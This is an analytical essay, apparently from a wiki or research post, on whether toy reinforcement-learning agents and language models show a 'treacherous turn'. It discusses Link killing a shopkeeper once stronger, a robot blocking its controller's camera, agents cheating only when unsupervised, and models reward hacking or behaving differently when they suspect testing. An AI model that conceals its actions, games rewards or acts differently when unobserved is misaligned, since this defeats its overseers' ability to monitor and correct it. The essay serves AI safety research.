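| Always take the short route | 17 | 47 | 32 |
| Take the short route only when unsupervised | 41 | 47 | 44 |

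An agent that couldn't see the supervisor would do best to take the long route whenever the chance of supervision was above 20 percent. Seeing him makes it worthwhile to switch routes, just as Link can turn only if it can tell which bow it has.

When Ashcraft and colleagues had the supervisor present in a random half of the episodes, their agents learned to switch with 100 percent accuracy. The researchers still count this as trojan training and report that no true turn arose here either. They argue that supervising a random half of the episodes provides the same mixture as running clean and poisoned worlds side by side.

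This classification is hard to defend. In the Link world, the team made crystals worthless whenever Link had the bow of light. Here the original reward already favours switching, and a 50 percent chance of supervision is the world's default setting. Leike and colleagues chose that setting so that the agent would experience episodes with and without supervision, as any agent learning from reward must. Training produced the behaviour only in the sense that it produces all behaviour in reinforcement learning. This does not settle whether the behaviour should be called a treacherous turn.

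Leike and colleagues had already found that two ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent, even without a planted trojan. They trained each agent 20 times for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Getting the agents to maximise the visible reward still took considerable tuning, because random moves explore a grid inefficiently. A lack of tuning could therefore explain some of the trouble in the Link world.

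The Absent Supervisor is also much easier to explore. The short route takes three steps and carries no penalty when nobody is watching, so an agent will soon find it by chance. Link, by contrast, has to kill someone, use a machine and pick up a heart before it gets any benefit.

But the agent does need some unsupervised experience. *Parenting* (2019) trained an agent through human feedback in a version of this world where the supervisor was always present, then removed him. The agent kept to the safe route in 96 of 100 trials and walked into a wall in the other four. It had not learned in training that the short route earned more reward when he was absent.

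### Other learners and language models

Whether switching emerges can also depend on the learning method. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, built a tiny world in which a supervisor simulates the agent and stops it from cheating in reality if it cheats in the simulation. Agents trained with an evolutionary method, which compares whole policies by their total reward, learned in all 100 runs to behave well in the simulation and cheat in reality. Agents trained with Q-learning tried to cheat in both, so the supervisor kept catching them.

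Language models have since played the Absent Supervisor as a text grid. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train models of four sizes. The prompts contained the grid and the available moves but didn't explain the rewards or the supervisor. The models did very badly before training, then quickly learned to use the short route.

In Çağatan and Zhao's experiments, the 14-billion-parameter model seems to have learned from the reward alone to switch routes depending on whether the supervisor was there, although they describe models of all sizes as locking into the shortcut. Its visible reward reached about 40. An agent that always takes the short route averages only 32, so the model must often have taken the long route under supervision. Its score fell to about 25 when the penalty counted in every episode, so it was still taking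 the short route when unsupervised. The 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 25 in two of three runs, which is possible for an agent that takes the short route whether or not the supervisor is there.

A few episodes may not be enough to produce the turn. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, two language models revised their own written instructions after seeing their rewards from a few episodes. In the typical run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended up taking the short route even in front of the supervisor, while Gemini 3 Flash took the long one.

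A more recent experiment falls between a turn that emerges and one that researchers train in. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave a language model several traits, including a strong goal of helping people and knowledge of how oversight works, but didn't show it examples of behaving differently when unobserved. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following business rules that made it less helpful to users, and monitored every training episode.

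The model earned no extra reward by switching in this training, because always following the rules would have scored just as well. Yet the gap between how often it followed the rules when monitored and when unmonitored grew from 1–18 percentage points to 43–95, depending on the environment. After the same training, a control model without the implanted traits showed no such effect in two of the three environments and a limited effect in the third.

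The agent in *Parenting* also trained only under supervision, and it mostly kept behaving well after the supervisor left. Researchers had already trained the language model towards a goal that conflicted with the rules and taught it what being watched meant, but most of the switching developed later, under a reward that did not require it.

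## Whether the learned behaviour is a treacherous turn

The agent in Trazzi's program fits the short definition of a treacherous turn, since it cooperates while it is weak and kills the shopkeeper once its arrows can't fail. The usual explanation of why an AI would do this involves more. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) divides Bostrom's scenario into three stages. At low intelligence, the AI can only do simple tasks that people want done, so it doesn't matter that its values differ from theirs. At an intermediate level, it realises that its values differ, that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on them, and that it can pretend until it is smarter. At a high level, it takes control. Link's behaviour resembles the first and third stages, but nothing in the program corresponds to the second.

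Five questions make the comparison more precise:

1. Does the agent's behaviour change with its power?
2. Does it cooperate in order to have power later?
3. Does it foresee what betrayal would gain before it has ever tried it?
4. Does it model the supervisor?
5. Does it hide its aims?

An AI can be dangerous without all five. Bostrom's AI that discovers electrodes, for example, never cooperated to gain power later and at first had nothing to hide. But the claim that good behaviour under testing is weak evidence of good goals is most worrying when an AI can look ahead and conceal its goals.

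### Applying the questions to the 2018 agent

Link's behaviour clearly changes with its power. The state number records which bow Link has but not the time, so only the bow can trigger the switch. The map returns to its starting position after every heart, so the trained Link has often been there with the bow of light. It should attack at once if it gets that bow at step 1, and keep delivering crystals past step 100 if it still doesn't have the bow.

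The bow of light arrives whatever Link does, even if it has spent 100 steps walking into the edge of the grid, so Link's cooperation isn't a means of getting the bow. A different program could make the bow depend on cooperation, for example by giving it only after Link had delivered five crystals, which would take about 54 steps at the pace of the scripted agent from 2025. Link might still deliver them just for the hearts, so a clean experiment would give no reward for those five deliveries and test whether Link made them anyway.

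Link also does not foresee the benefit of killing the shopkeeper. When it first shoots him, its table contains no information about what follows, and it discovers the reward by killing him. At 4.64 steps per heart, a Link that attacks throughout the second half of an episode kills him about 21 times, so 100 such episodes contain more than 2,000 killings. Trazzi acknowledged in the comments that Link performs multiple turns during training.

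Link has no model of the shopkeeper, because Q-learning stores the values of actions, not predictions of what anyone will do. If a jammed door with the same odds and penalties replaced the shopkeeper, every number in the program would stay the same. Link would behave the same way, but breaking a door would not count as treachery.

ZachWeems, a commenter on the post, suggested that a supervisor, unlike an ordinary part of the environment such as a lamp that a robot switches on to see better, exerts pressure to stop the agent from altering it. In the 2018 gridworld, this pressure comes only from fixed penalties, and the shopkeeper never adapts to what Link does.

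*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the subject, offers a useful standard for judging whether Link hides its aims. By that standard, a model that states a commitment and then fails to act on it is deceptive only if the statement gives users false beliefs about the model's behaviour, and they then trust or deploy it in ways that benefit it. The shopkeeper has no beliefs, so Link cannot deceive it. A person who watched only the first 100 steps of an episode might misjudge Link, but Link would gain nothing from the mistake.

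### "Learns to deceive"

Trazzi's post describes the result in two incompatible ways. The opening summary says the agent "learns to deceive an overseer". The results section says that Link eventually shows its "true intentions", and that this illustrates an AI smart enough to model its own gains in capability.

Near the end, Trazzi retracts most of this. He explains that Link learned two behaviours based on a variable it could observe, under rewards that forced it to behave while the supervisor was a threat. He concludes that Link had not "modeled" the supervisor or "concealed" its intentions, and he thinks that modelling concealment would require a more complex environment.

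The caveat is right, and the summary is wrong because it describes how an episode looks to someone who already knows Bostrom's story. The phrase "true intentions" suggests that Link wanted to kill the shopkeeper all along and was holding back, but with the ordinary bow, Link earns more by serving him.

### Weems's objection and the sordid stumble

Weems liked the demonstration but objected to its name. Weems argued that in a treacherous turn, the agent understands its environment well enough to predict what it would gain by misbehaving before it does anything overt. Link has to learn how to misbehave over many trials, as Goertzel, not Bostrom, predicted. Trazzi accepted both points and agreed that the program did not yet illustrate a treacherous turn correctly, but considered it a step towards one.

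Baum and colleagues call Goertzel's prediction the sordid stumble. It concerns the middle stage of Bostrom's scenario, in which a moderately intelligent AI pretends to have good values. Goertzel expects such an AI to misbehave before it has learned that people object or how to fake good behaviour. People would still be smarter than the AI and in control of it, so they would notice and reprogram it or shut it down.

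Goertzel argues that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to actually acquire human values than to fake them, because a "web of lies" quickly becomes complicated. His *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* proposes that an AI will probably adopt human values sincerely if people teach it interactively while its intelligence grows towards the human level. On the other side, the LessWrong reference entry suggests that many tasks may reward greater general capability, while few reward having exactly the same goals as a human. The more this is so, the less likely an AI is to stumble, meaning to reveal its undesirable values before it can hide them.

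Weems's description fits Link's training well. An untrained Link acts more or less at random. If it has a clear shot at the shopkeeper in one step out of 20, and takes it one time in eight, it shoots at him 1.25 times per episode on average, so anyone watching the first few episodes would see this behaviour.

However, a stumble protects people only if somebody responds to it. In the program, the map resets and training continues, so Link learns from its early attacks when attacking is rewarded. Baum and colleagues note that even an AI unskilled at deception can succeed if people aren't trying hard to notice, and nobody in the 2018 gridworld is trying to notice.

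Whether the behaviour looks like a treacherous turn also depends on how much of Link's history an observer has seen. Someone who watched the training saw many clumsy attacks, while a new shopkeeper who met only the trained Link would see 100 steps of good service before Link killed them.

### A newsfeed that manipulates from the start

Goertzel's argument treats lying as a separate, difficult skill that a beginner would practise where people could see it. Trazzi and Armstrong challenged this in 2019 with an imaginary newsfeed. A company accused of bias promises to show people only unbiased stories, and it trains a system on readers' labels of "biased" and "unbiased". The system is scored on these labels, so it learns to choose stories that seem unbiased to readers who are themselves biased. It does this from the beginning, when it is still very crude.

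The manipulation then grows in small steps. The system might discover by chance that placing one blatantly biased story among twenty others leads some readers to label the other twenty unbiased. Later it might discover that certain stories change readers' opinions, and use them to push people towards opinions that make them easier to please. With enough experience, it could develop a general method that works on everyone. It could even learn to hide its abilities. If readers feel tricked when they find out a machine wrote their news, the system scores better by writing obviously artificial stories. The system never decides to start lying, so there is no clumsy first lie to catch.

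This is a good answer to the claim that a stumble has to come first. But the newsfeed doesn't make a treacherous turn either, because its behaviour never reverses as it gains power. Its behaviour also goes unnoticed only while the company has no measure of bias other than the labels.

One reader proposed testing such a system on simulated people, in a world where the developers could detect manipulation. The system would then have to either manipulate the simulated people and reveal itself, or hold back so that the developers would trust it. Holding back for that reason would meet the conditions that Link does not meet.

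### A turn on the first attempt

Rohin Shah, who had asked for Link's capability to grow organically, also thought the demonstration would be much more convincing if Link turned the first time. Shah thought this would be hard to achieve in any complex environment with 2018 methods.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso asked why Link couldn't simply plan, since the rules of this world were available. A planner that knew the rules, including the clock, could work out before its first move that it should deliver crystals for 100 steps and then kill the shopkeeper. Shah agreed that this would work, but thought it would be more interesting if the agent had to cope with rules it didn't know.

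Trazzi imagined a learner that faced many different supervisors and came to understand that, with the kind that punishes it, it should wait to take over until it was more capable. He knew of no algorithm that could generalise this way. Shah suspected that a toy version was possible if the agent had strong built-in assumptions that let it learn its supervisor's preferences quickly, but called this an intuition and didn't have time to build one.

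An anonymous commenter defended the program as it stood. Trazzi trained Link for 2,000 episodes, and the commenter argued that one could think of the first 1,999 as happening in Link's mind before it makes its "real" decisions in the last. The commenter granted that a real AI couldn't predict the future, but said it would have sophisticated tools for prediction.

On this reading, Link imagines 399,800 steps and then acts for 200. This answers Weems's objection, because Link has never really attacked anyone before the final episode. But Link would need an accurate simulator of a world it had never entered, including the odds of missing the shopkeeper and the penalty for a miss. In the program, the gridworld itself is that simulator. The defence therefore assumes Link already has the knowledge that would be hardest to get, which makes Link an inefficient version of Garriga-Alonso's planner.

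Even a small error in the simulator could ruin the plan. With the scripted agent's step counts, attacking is worthwhile once a shot kills about 94 percent of the time. If Link wrongly believed the ordinary bow killed 95 percent of the time, it would attack at the start of its only real episode, and half of its shots would miss. *AI Risk Demos* has a similar example, in which a robot needs 11 moves to crush its controller, but the controller shuts it down after 10. A planner that didn't know about the time limit would fail every time. An agent that plans from a faulty model of its supervisor can therefore stumble even if it doesn't learn by trial and error.

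The defence also does not address the other problems. The bow of light still arrives whatever Link does, and Link still has nobody to mislead. Trazzi's 2021 idea of allowing a single real killing would reduce the warnings but not eliminate them. He suggested using Dyna-Q, which in its basic form simulates only events the agent has already experienced, so Link would have to kill the shopkeeper once before it could practise.

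### The robot that blocks the camera

Armstrong's block-pushing world, where a robot can push a block in front of its controller's camera, came closer to concealment than the 2018 gridworld did. *A toy model of the control problem* lists five things a planning robot's model could include. Without the first, the robot can't do anything useful. If it lacks any of the other four, it pushes one block into the hole and the controller switches it off, as the designers intended. With all five and enough computing power, it can find the plan that blocks the camera.

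He later programmed a simplified version with a planner, which he describes in *Toy model of the AI control problem*. The planner calculates the value of every action in every situation by repeatedly going over the whole table. The number of passes, or depth, roughly measures how far ahead the robot can predict.

| Depth | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Moves randomly |
| 3 | Crashes itself quickly to avoid losing more reward |
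| 6 | Pushes one box into the hole, and the camera turns it off |
| 17 | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes |
| 20 | Blocks the camera and pushes in all the boxes as efficiently as possible |

Someone who tested the robot at depths 6 to 16 would see no attempt to block the camera, and at depth 17 would see a successful one. This is fairly close to the organic growth that Shah wanted. The robot also withholds information by blocking the camera, which is the controller's only way of knowing what is in the hole. But at depth 6 it obeys because it can't see far enough ahead to find a better option, not because it is trying to reach depth 17.

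The neural network in Gwern's version found the trick by trial and error instead, so an agent can learn concealment without foresight. Gwern reported that the network learned to push a block into the hole within 3,000 actions, and by 30,000 seemed to have learned to move a block into the camera's row first, though it was hard to tell what it was doing.

In *A toy model of the control problem*, Armstrong also considers a controller that tries to predict the robot by running the robot's program. If the robot can run the controller's program too, each prediction depends on the other, and the calculation usually doesn't settle. So once the robot can predict the controller, the controller can no longer predict the robot. This can't happen in the 2018 gridworld, because the shopkeeper makes no predictions and Link doesn't need to predict him.

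### The networks from 2025

Ashcraft and colleagues say their neural networks did not make a "true" treacherous turn, because the team explicitly trained the behaviour. In their view, a true turn would emerge from a complex environment or a badly specified objective. This criterion depends on how the behaviour arose, so it can classify two agents differently even if they behave identically.

On the five questions, their networks do about as well as the 2018 agent. They usually changed their behaviour when the bow of light arrived. But the bow never arrived partway through a trojan training episode, so the networks trained that way can't have learned to serve the shopkeeper in order to get it. They had practised attacking, and the imitating network had copied a script that attacks. If a network's good behaviour without the bow misleads a later user, the trainers rather than the network arranged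 that.

Ashcraft and colleagues also describe the turn as good behaviour during training followed by different behaviour in deployment, when the supervisor can't prevent it. No agent trained in the Link world fits this description, because they all learned from attacks during training.

| | 2018 agent | Planner given the 2018 rules | Block-pushing planner | 2025 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes with power | Yes | Yes | Yes, as it predicts further ahead | Usually |
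| Cooperates to have power later | No | No | No | No |
| Foresees the payoff before trying | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models the supervisor | No | Only as fixed rules | Only as a fixed rule | No |
| Hides its aims | No | No | Hides its actions from the camera | No |

None of these agents cooperates in order to gain power later. A Link that died whenever it missed would at least have a reason to survive until it got the better bow, but nobody has reported running that version.

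### Knowledge from reading

In his reply to Weems, Trazzi pointed out that an agent can predict the payoff of misbehaving only if it knows how overseers act and what they punish. If it hasn't learned this from experience, it must have learned it elsewhere, perhaps by reading books or Wikipedia. He could not implement such an agent in 2018.

Language models do learn from such texts. How they use that knowledge is separate evidence about treacherous turns, and it does not validate the gridworld, whose agent was not trained on text. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, found in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will affect later training. A model would need such reasoning to protect bad goals by behaving well in training, but GLM-5.3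 appeared to think it was protecting goals that its developers wanted. Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. In a small, tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat by taking a shortcut. It did so in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. But as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little indication of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. Unlike these models, which responded to signs of training or testing, Link changes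 its behaviour when it gets a better weapon.
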